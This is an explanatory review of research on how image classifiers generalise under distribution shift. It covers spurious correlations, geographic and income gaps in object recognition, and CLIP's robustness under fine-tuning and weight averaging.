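Suppose one classifier uses only a feature with class means of ±1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and another uses only a feature with class means of ±0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have a probit of 1.5, or 93.3% accuracy. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features lowers the accuracies to 91.0% and 61.6%, because the noise is half as large as the first feature's spread but five times as large as the second's. If the noise is instead half as large as each feature's own spread, both accuracies fall to 91.0%.

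Miller and colleagues tested this prediction by adding noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, and the $R^2$ between ordinary and shifted accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The prediction also fits the earlier finding that random noise mainly disturbs fine detail, so networks that rely on such detail should lose more accuracy than equally accurate ones that don't.

The model is still only a partial explanation. It has two classes and linear classifiers, and it can't predict which real shifts will behave like fog and which like noise. Mania and Sra proposed a more general condition. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) summarises it in two parts: examples are about as likely under the shift as before, and a more accurate model rarely fails on an example that a less accurate one gets right.

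### Why the line is weak evidence that gains transfer

If two shifted test sets each follow ID accuracy closely, they must rank models in nearly the same order, even if no method makes a model robust to both. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of the two shifted scores with ID accuracy, and $p$ their partial correlation once ID accuracy is held fixed. The correlation between the two shifted scores is then

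$$r_{12} = r_1 r_2 + p\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

The $R^2$ between ordinary and shifted accuracy is 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2. If both values come from the same models, the correlation between accuracy on the two shifted sets, $r_{12}$, must lie between 0.992 and 1. Even if $R^2$ were only 0.75 for each set, $r_{12}$ would be at least 0.5.

Boglioni and colleagues avoid this problem for language models by using partial correlations. Effective robustness, the distance from the line, serves the same purpose for robustness interventions.

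### When better ID accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy

A model with higher ID accuracy can do much worse under shift if it relies on a pattern that is helpful in one dataset but misleading in the other. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of the training photographs but in only 10% of the shifted ones. A model that uses only the background scores 90% on the ID test and 10% under shift, while one that uses only the animal might score 80% on both.

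Teney and colleagues looked for such trade-offs on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. They repeated the retraining with ten seeds, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed the members of each set to rely on different features.

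For nearly every network, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The classifiers trained with the penalty covered a wider range and showed the pattern more clearly. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with ID accuracy to a peak, then fell.

The trade-off disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes. These models formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and very different shifted accuracy. A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues had found this vertical pattern and reported no trade-offs. Teney and colleagues argue that such studies missed the trade-offs because they compared different architectures, which often behave alike, instead of following one model through training.

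They found downward trends of varying strength on four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, which places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the species. Another was WildTime-arXiv, which tests classifiers of research papers on papers from later years. On both, ID accuracy and shifted accuracy often peaked at different points in training.

These results are good evidence that trade-offs occur, but the ordinary Camelyon17 classifiers differed little in ID accuracy. The trade-offs matter most for late decisions, such as when to stop training or which of several similar runs to keep. A developer who makes those decisions by ID accuracy can miss the best model for the new conditions, but choosing by accuracy on shifted images requires labelled examples from those conditions.

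#### Memorising wrong labels

Wrong training labels can also make accuracy on shifted images fall as ordinary accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. They trained some networks on the original labels and others on labels corrupted with a probability of 0.5.

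With the original labels, in-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together. With noisy labels, they moved in opposite directions among networks that had memorised every training label. They still rose together among networks that had not, for instance because training stopped early, but the correlation was weaker. On Colored MNIST, the correlation was similarly positive with little label noise and negative with a lot. Further tests suggested that the negative correlation also required the misleading clue.

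The explanation is that a model can't memorise a wrong label using the features that really indicate the class, so it puts weight on many irrelevant ones. Each weight is small and does little harm on familiar data. But a shift can move many irrelevant features at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier that uses $k$ irrelevant features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. Under a shift that pushes against those weights by an average of $\gamma$, a positive example that the classifier gets right becomes an error with probability at least

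$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

where $C$ is the highest score the classifier gives any example and $\sigma$ measures the randomness of the shift. The theorem applies when $C$ is no larger than $k\tau\gamma$.

Suppose $C$ is 2, every irrelevant weight is 0.01, and the average push is 0.5. With 1,000 irrelevant features, the total push is $1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 5$, enough to reverse any positive prediction. If $\sigma = 1$, then $\Gamma = 45$ and an error is almost certain. With 400 features, the total push is only 2, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

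More data doesn't necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same error rate has more wrong labels to memorise. In a linear simulation, adding noisy data raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. The satellite experiment had far more label noise than a carefully checked dataset like ImageNet, and stopping training early kept the relationship between the two accuracies positive. The result therefore applies mainly to models that memorise large, badly labelled datasets.

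### Whether a benchmark with a clean line can test for shortcuts

On many benchmarks for domain generalisation, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher accuracy on shifted data, and ordinary training does about as well as any other method. Yet one might expect models that learn the training data too well to score worse on a good test for spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these benchmarks do not test what they are supposed to test.

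Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. If patients at a second hospital also have tubes, the model will do well there too, so testing it there won't reveal the mistake. The model would still fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

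*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, states that for a test to be useful, the spurious pattern must reverse or become much less informative under the shift. Benchmarks where it reverses do not show a strong positive correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the widely used datasets they checked still show this correlation, and they recommend using benchmarks that don't.

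The argument is convincing for spurious correlations, but a benchmark can lack a linear trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy and still be a poor test. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 breaks the trend by changing the covariance, without reversing any shortcut. On Camelyon17, similar patches from a few slides can weaken the trend. A benchmark with a clear trend can still be useful for other purposes. FMoW, for example, is a fair test of how well satellite image classifiers work on images from later years, even if it reveals little about shortcuts.

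#### Benchmarks for shortcuts also disagree

Gains may not transfer between two tests even when both contain spurious correlations. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published results for 22 training methods, scoring each by its accuracy on the group of examples it classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, a set of faces, and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, which shows objects in varied contexts. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

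To find out why, the researchers trained two versions of the same network on each benchmark, one in the ordinary way and one that gave more weight to rare groups. They then calculated

$$K = \ln\frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

A high $K$ means that the shortcut causes much of the task's difficulty, since discouraging its use helps a lot. $K$ was 2.39 on CelebA, 1.32 on Waterbirds and −0.47 on NICO++. NICO++ is apparently hard for other reasons, so a method that removes shortcuts can help little there. For most of the benchmarks that passed the researchers' basic checks, agreement was higher with benchmarks that had a similar $K$. Bell and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most like one's own data, not by its average over all benchmarks.

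Shortcuts also make shifted accuracy harder to predict by other means. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels, and they failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations between groups and categories. When the researchers formed groups from single categories of PACS, which had no such correlations, the estimates ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

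*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a dataset combines several sources and the relationship between source and label changes. Worst-group accuracy before the shift did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after it, but the size of the change did. The comparison used only five random seeds, so the absence of a correlation is weak evidence.

### What a pooled test set can hide

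Even when models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also tend to score higher on a shifted test set, that set may contain many images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such images with a method called OODSelect. It uses a table of which models got which shifted images right to look for a set of $S$ images that minimises the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the set.

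Trying every possible set would take too long, so OODSelect gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. It minimises

$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}, \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) + \lambda\,(S - \lVert s\rVert_1)^2$$

where $s$ is the list of weights. The second term keeps their total close to $S$. The researchers used some models to select the images and others to measure the final correlation.

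For each dataset, the table shows the largest reported subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Dataset | Shift | Shifted examples | Largest subset | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | New hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | Demographic groups mentioned | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
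| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | New hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects) | New photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | New hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | New camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects) | Photographs and art to sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the selected 77%. The signs can differ because gains on the remaining images can outweigh losses on the selected ones. If a better model loses 2 points on the selected 77% and gains 15 on the other 23%, its overall accuracy still rises by about 2 points.

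A search this flexible will find some subset that fits, so the controls matter. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, while subsets of the images misclassified most often had correlations near zero, so the selected images are not just the hardest ones. The X-ray result also held, with a different strength, when the researchers selected images using some architecture families and tested the subset on others.

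Wrong labels could produce a similar pattern, because a better model's predictions should differ from them more often. But the researchers also tested vision-language models, which can classify images without training on the task, and found positive correlations of 0.62 or more on the selected images. Mislabelled images would probably have lowered the accuracy of the better of those models too. The evidence isn't conclusive, since some of the models may have been pretrained on these public datasets.

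The features that the selected images share are harder to identify. Those from the new wildlife camera included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones showed centred bobcats in daylight. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had certain conditions of the lung lining, compared with 61% overall. Automatically generated descriptions of the other subsets were unreliable, and the researchers point out that some misleading features may be invisible to people.

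A negative correlation also doesn't show how many points the better models lose. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their preprint that the usual positive correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling, but in their conference abstract they say only that it "can be". The weaker wording fits the results better, because the subset was large on the X-rays and tiny on PACS. A developer can still use in-distribution accuracy to predict average performance on many shifts, but a hospital would need to check separately that a model with a better average is not worse for some of its patients.

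## Object recognition across countries and household incomes

A classifier with high average accuracy can still do badly in some countries. On StreetView StoreFronts, models trained on North American shop fronts made about twice as many errors in France as in North America. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) found that commercial image-recognition services were about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on household items from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

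In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether progress on ImageNet had improved recognition of household objects photographed around the world. They ran 98 vision models, from small networks trained on ImageNet to large versions of CLIP, on two collections of these photographs.

### Dollar Street and GeoDE

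Dollar Street began as a project of Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that sent photographers into people's homes. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) turned the pictures into a dataset of 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries. The photographers spent up to a day in each home and worked through a list of 289 topics, such as stoves and toothbrushes. Gapminder estimated each household's income from what it consumed per adult, including food it grew itself, and adjusted for local prices. Monthly incomes range from $27 to $19,671.

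The labels describe what an object is used for, so if family members clean their teeth with their hands, a picture of a hand may have the label "toothbrush".

For *GeoDE* (2023), Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object. The 61,940 images are spread roughly evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. The researchers asked for well-lit, unobstructed objects that filled at least a quarter of the picture. The contributors had internet access, which some homes in Dollar Street lack.

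An ImageNet classifier can only answer with one of its 1,000 classes, so someone has to decide which answers count as correct. Richards and colleagues used an existing list for 96 Dollar Street topics, which accepts one ImageNet class for each, and made a more generous list for GeoDE:

| Object | Accepted on Dollar Street | Accepted on GeoDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | medicine cabinet | pill bottle, medicine cabinet |
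| Home or house | manufactured home | cliff dwelling, mobile home, barn, home theater, boathouse |
| Cooking pot | skillet | frying pan, hot pot, Crock Pot, cauldron, Dutch oven, wok |
| Toy | toyshop | teddy bear, toy store |
| Toilet | toilet seat | (not in GeoDE) |
| Roof | tile roof | (not in GeoDE) |

CLIP can choose among any written labels, so most of the CLIP models chose among each dataset's own labels instead.

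### Slower progress than on other shifted test sets

For each test set, Richards and colleagues fitted a line relating accuracy on that set to ImageNet accuracy, and took its slope as the rate of progress. A slope of 0.5 means that accuracy on the test set rises by half a point for each extra point on ImageNet.

| Test set | Slope | Slope divided by Dollar Street's | $R^2$ | Gain over the range of models (points) |
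| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar Street | 0.53 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 18.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 2.2 | 0.99 | 37.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 2.6 | 0.75 | 63.0 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 2.8 | 0.90 | 51.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 2.8 | 0.74 | 73.4 |

The paper's main result is that progress on the standard benchmarks was 2.5 times as fast as on the geographic data, but its own average for Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R is a ratio of 2.7.

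Gains on ImageNet carried over to Dollar Street, but the resulting gains were small. The $R^2$ between ImageNet and Dollar Street accuracy is 0.93, higher than for ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so ImageNet accuracy is a good guide to which model will do better on Dollar Street.

The gains were larger on GeoDE, at 33.5 points, close to the gain on ImageNetV2. The average gain on Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R was 62.8 points, 1.9 times the gain on GeoDE. The paper describes the difference in progress as consistent across the two geographic datasets, but the difference looks considerably smaller on GeoDE.

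ImageNet is also a weak guide to practical gains on some tasks other than recognizing household objects. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical datasets. On several of them, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better.

### The gap between Europe and Africa

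Richards and colleagues also measured the regional gap, the largest difference in a model's accuracy between any two regions, which in practice was Europe minus Africa. The published version of their paper, *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024), shows the gap on Dollar Street growing from 5.4 points to 19.1 as ImageNet accuracy rises. The models improved in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. On GeoDE, the gap did not clearly grow or shrink as ImageNet accuracy rose.

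The gap on Dollar Street did more than triple, but only relative to the weakest networks. It already averaged 14.5 points for the ResNets, a 2015 design, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model, so most of the growth came between the weakest models and the ResNets.

Like the generalisation gap, the regional gap in percentage points tends to be smaller for weak models, which could explain much of that growth. If Europe is always 0.8 ahead of Africa on the logit scale, a model that scores 5% in Africa scores 10.5% in Europe, a gap of 5.5 points, and one that scores 30% in Africa scores 48.8% in Europe, a gap of 18.8. These accuracies are invented, but the resulting gaps are close to the published ones, even though relative difficulty stays the same. The gap in points still matters to the people whose belongings the model fails to recognise, but it isn't good evidence that newer models are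 more biased towards Europe.

### What produces the gap

#### Income

Differences between regions partly reflect differences in wealth. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) studied about 14,000 Dollar Street images. In their breakdown, 55% of the African images came from low-income homes, while none of the European images did. When Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested several ImageNet networks, the correct label was among the top five guesses for 18.0% of images from the poorest quarter of the income range, compared with 57.4% from the richest quarter.

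Richards and colleagues used one CLIP model to compare Europe with Africa within single income quartiles. The gap was 6.6 points in one quartile and 8.7 in another, about half the overall gaps in other models, although incomes still vary within a quartile.

#### Labels

Dollar Street's categories match ImageNet's classes poorly enough to distort the results. A model gets no credit for recognising a pill bottle as medicine. The mismatch probably also hurts poorer homes more, since a pit latrine has no toilet seat and a thatched roof is not a tile roof. It would also lower the slope. If even a perfect recogniser could score only 60%, a real improvement of 10 points would show up as about 6.

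But it can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's 17-point gap arose with Dollar Street's own labels.

Those labels could mean different things in different places. Gustafson and colleagues' annotators, all from Southeast Asia, disagreed with the labels of 18.1% of the images. The researchers then showed the disputed images to people in several other countries. Annotators from the region where an image was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for annotators from other regions. Regional differences in what a word means therefore seem to matter little, though a fair number of the labels may be wrong.

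#### Image quality

Resolution explains very little of the variation in accuracy, with a correlation below 0.05. Lighting and framing may matter more, because dark or partly hidden objects were common among CLIP's mistakes in poorer homes. GeoDE's instructions ruled out such pictures, and its regional gaps are much smaller, at 5.0 points for the average ResNet. GeoDE's broader labels and different contributors could also explain the smaller gaps.

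#### The objects themselves

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* suggested that household items look different across countries and incomes, and appear in different surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. GeoDE is good evidence for this because it controls the quality of the photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CLIP scored 85.8% on photographs from Europe and 78.7% on those from Africa. It recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but only 67% in East Asia, and 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region fell outside the range expected if region made no difference. This was still true of 21 objects under a stricter threshold that allowed for testing 40 objects.

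Gustafson and colleagues tried to identify which differences between images matter for recognition. Annotators compared each Dollar Street image with three typical pictures of the same object and marked how it differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, colour and texture. Unusual texture was 88% more common among CLIP's mistakes than among all images. Annotators marked it on 10.2% of images from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

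However, texture can't explain most of the gap. CLIP's top-five accuracy was 25.7 points lower in low-income homes than in high-income ones. Even if CLIP had failed on every low-income image marked for texture, correcting all those errors would recover only about 10 points. The typical pictures were also mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and this selection alone would probably make images that differ from them harder for similar models.

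### Robustness methods and scale

The methods that help with altered images did little to narrow the regional gap. Richards and colleagues tested one ResNet-50 for each method, including anti-aliasing, which makes a network less sensitive to small shifts of the image, and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another.

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Gap on Dollar Street (points) | Gap on GeoDE (points) |
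| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 15.2 | 5.0 |
| "Deep AugMix" | 76.7% | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Texture debiasing | 76.7% | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Anti-aliasing | 77.4% | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 14.2 | 3.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 16.1 | 4.4 |

Only AugMix reduced both gaps, by 0.9 and 1.9 points. The other four reduced one and increased the other.

Improving accuracy on some low-income images does not necessarily narrow the gap between income groups. Gustafson and colleagues reported that texture debiasing raised a ResNet-50's top-five accuracy from 25.2% to 29.3% on low-income images marked for texture. Those are only a tenth of the low-income images, so the gain amounts to about 0.4 points across all of them. With texture debiasing, the Dollar Street gap in the table above grew by a point.

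Larger models and training sets did not reduce the gaps either. The gaps seemed to grow with scale on average, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a trend.

Methods designed to remove shortcuts look no more promising. Bell and colleagues calculated a low $K$ for Dollar Street, which suggests that spurious correlations are not its main difficulty. They also tried three rules for choosing a training method from results on other benchmarks. The rules led to three different methods, which all scored about 59% in the worst region.

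### More representative training data

Changing the data had much larger effects. Richards and colleagues took a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on Dollar Street images. The paper reports the full experiment twice, with different gaps:

| Training of the last layer | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street gap (points) | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE gap (points) |
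| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet only | 23.5% | 17.1 | 65.4% | 4.9 |
| 5% of the Dollar Street training images | 52.8% | 9.2 | 71.5% | 4.0 |
| All of them, main result | 76.8% | 5.5 | 77.0% | 1.6 |
| All of them, appendix | 76.9% | 1.8 | 76.6% | 4.3 |

The gap on Dollar Street clearly shrank. It is unclear whether that improvement transferred to GeoDE, because the two rows of GeoDE results conflict, and the one in the appendix shows the gap shrinking by only 0.6 points. Average accuracy on GeoDE rose by more than 11 points in both rows.

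Retraining only the ViT's last layer on 5% of the training images more than doubled its accuracy. Evidently, the ViT could already tell many of these objects apart, but its last layer was giving them the wrong names. Retraining teaches the last layer both what Dollar Street's labels mean and what the objects look like in more places, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two on accuracy.

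A second experiment does isolate the effect of geography. The researchers fine-tuned a ViT on a fixed number of Dollar Street images and raised the share from Europe and the Americas from 50% to 100%. The gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also kept the number of training images at 38,353 but replaced most of the ImageNet photographs with GeoDE ones. Average accuracy on GeoDE rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 points to 3.3. Some of that gain comes from training on photographs collected in the same way as the test images. On 13 kinds of object in Dollar Street, average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%, so less than half of the GeoDE gain transferred. The method is expensive, at $1.08 per image.

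Carefully selecting existing images may be cheaper than collecting new ones. DINOv2, a model of modest size trained on automatically curated data, had the smallest GeoDE gap of the 98 models, at 2.5 points, but its gap on Dollar Street was still large.

### Newer vision-language models

It is still unclear whether the gap for household objects has narrowed in current vision-language models. The closest recent evidence comes from *From Pixels to Places* (2025), which tested how well models could identify where a photograph was taken. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, almost always identified the country correctly in places such as North America and Australia, but their accuracy fell sharply in countries that the paper describes as less represented in training data. This doesn't mean they would fail to recognise a stove in those countries, since a model can name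 an object without identifying the country it is in.

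## CLIP: how much of its robustness comes from its training data

CLIP did far better than any earlier model on the shifted versions of ImageNet, although it struggled, as other models did, with household objects from poorer homes. Most of the evidence suggests that the ImageNet gains came from its training images. The variety of these images may have taught CLIP to recognise objects under unfamiliar conditions. Alternatively, the conditions may already have been familiar, because the training images included many drawings, paintings and toys. The gains should carry over to a new kind of image only if the first explanation is correct.

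### Matching images to captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text on the web, rather than from labelled photographs.

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder $g$ that turns an image into a list of numbers and a text encoder $h$ that turns text into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the text belongs to the image and dissimilar when it belongs to another image. This kind of training objective is called a contrastive loss. *CLIP*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, describes the task as picking the right text for an image out of 32,768 randomly chosen ones.

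To classify photographs, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a whippet", and CLIP picks the caption closest to the image:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_j\,\langle g(x), h(s_j)\rangle$$

where $s_j$ is the caption for class $j$ and the brackets stand for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the image encoder gives (0.8, 0.6), the whippet caption is (0.6, 0.8) and the candle caption is (1, 0). The similarities are 0.96 and 0.80, so the answer is "whippet". This is zero-shot classification, because the model has had no labelled examples of the task. The encoded captions do the same job as the last layer of an ordinary classifier, so a developer can use them as one and train them further.

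The wording of the captions makes a difference. On ObjectNet, using that dataset's own class names instead of ImageNet's raises accuracy by 2.3 points.

### Shifted accuracy at equal ImageNet accuracy

The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on it, almost exactly the score of an ordinary ResNet-50, so the two are easy to compare under distribution shift. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists the CLIP scores below, which come from Radford's paper. The ordinary score on ImageNetV2 is predicted from the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, and the other two ordinary scores are ResNet-50's.

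| Test set | Ordinary model with 76% on ImageNet | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2% | 77.2% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, since ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. But even the network pretrained on a billion Instagram images scored only 45.4% on it. CLIP also scored 70.0% on ObjectNet, only about 6 points below its ImageNet score, while earlier leading models had dropped 40 to 45 points.

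CLIP's robustness gains appeared on several natural shifts at once, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, where years of work on training methods had achieved very little.

CLIP classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI gives this as an example of CLIP generalising poorly to images that its training data did not cover.

### What happened when CLIP was fitted to ImageNet

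CLIP's developers suspected that models trained on ImageNet score well on it partly by learning its peculiarities. To test this, they froze CLIP's image encoder and trained a new last layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets did not rise.

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment and also fine-tuned the whole network. The last column of the table shows results for their method, which averages the weights of the original and the fully fine-tuned model.

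| Test set | Zero-shot | New last layer | Whole network fine-tuned | Averaged weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
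| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

The new last layer helped on ImageNetV2, whose creators had copied ImageNet's collection process, and hurt on the other four benchmarks. The image encoder stayed the same, so CLIP still extracted the same features from each image. The new layer must have given more weight to features that separate ImageNet's photographs well but paintings less well.

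Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy on ImageNet by one more point but lowered average accuracy under distribution shift by another 4 points. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model scored more than 12 points below the zero-shot model.

### Why fine-tuning can cost robustness

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer, on ten distribution shifts. In one, the training images of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. In another, the training satellite images came from North America and the test images came from Africa and Europe.

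Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on in-distribution (ID) tests (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower average accuracy under distribution shift (59.3% against 66.2%). For a CLIP model adapted to ImageNet, the largest differences were on ImageNet-R (52.4% against 70.6%) and ImageNet-A (27.8% against 45.7%).

Their explanation uses a very simple network,

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

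where $B$ turns the input into features and $v$ is the last layer. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct outputs, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If the training inputs have no component in a direction $u$, so that $Xu = 0$, then $\nabla_B \hat L\,u = 0$ as well, and fine-tuning never changes the features in that direction. It does change the features in directions that occur in training, and the last layer adapts to those changes. On unfamiliar inputs, the adapted last layer is therefore applied to features that fine-tuning has not changed.

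Suppose an input has two numbers, the correct output is their sum, and pretraining has found the perfect feature, $B = (1, 1)$. All the training inputs lie along the first axis, for example (1, 0) with output 1. Linear probing keeps $B$ fixed and finds $v = 1$, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and changes $v$ and $B$ together. With very small steps, it ends at $v \approx 0.79$ and $B \approx (1.27, 1)$. The training input still gives 0.79 × 1.27 = 1, but the unfamiliar input (0, 1) gives 0.79 instead of 1.

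The remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole model from there. In the example, the error is already zero when fine-tuning starts, so the weights don't change. In the experiments, this two-step method averaged 85.7% accuracy on in-distribution tests and 68.9% under shift, better than either method alone. From the published averages, its accuracy on the four shifted ImageNet sets works out to about 61%, compared with 48% for full fine-tuning and 58% for linear probing.

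Kumar and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of animal pictures. The features moved by 0.0188 for familiar species and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, a small difference in the predicted direction. The two-step method provides stronger evidence, because it moved the features less than a tenth as far and performed better under distribution shift.

The result depends on a good pretrained network and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the unfamiliar animals, 71% to 66%. Full fine-tuning also did better on CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles CIFAR-10, scoring 92.3% to linear probing's 82.7%.

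Fine-tuning can hurt CLIP's performance under distribution shift even when it starts from a last layer that already works well. Wortsman and colleagues built such a layer from CLIP's encoded captions, and the fine-tuned model still lost almost 5 points on average.

### Averaging the weights of two models

Wortsman and colleagues call their method WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and $\theta_1$ for those of the fine-tuned one, the new model has the weights

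$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after it becomes 0.25. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original.

The equally weighted average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models beat both of them on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets (last column of the table above). Much of this gain is accuracy that had been lost in fine-tuning. On ImageNet-R, for instance, the averaged model is 9.6 points better than the fine-tuned model but only 0.4 points better than the zero-shot one.

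The method also improved on fine-tuning under six quite different shifts, while lowering accuracy on the matching ordinary test by at most 0.3 points:

| Shift | Gain over the fine-tuned model (points) |
| --- | --- |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 23.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 9.0 |
| iWildCam (new wildlife cameras) | 6.2 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.7 |

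Few robustness interventions have worked so consistently. The method helped even on the wildlife and satellite tests, where zero-shot CLIP scored below 30%, so it doesn't need a zero-shot model that is good at the task. It also worked on other large pretrained models, though the gain was only 2.2 points for one pretrained on 300 million labelled Google images.

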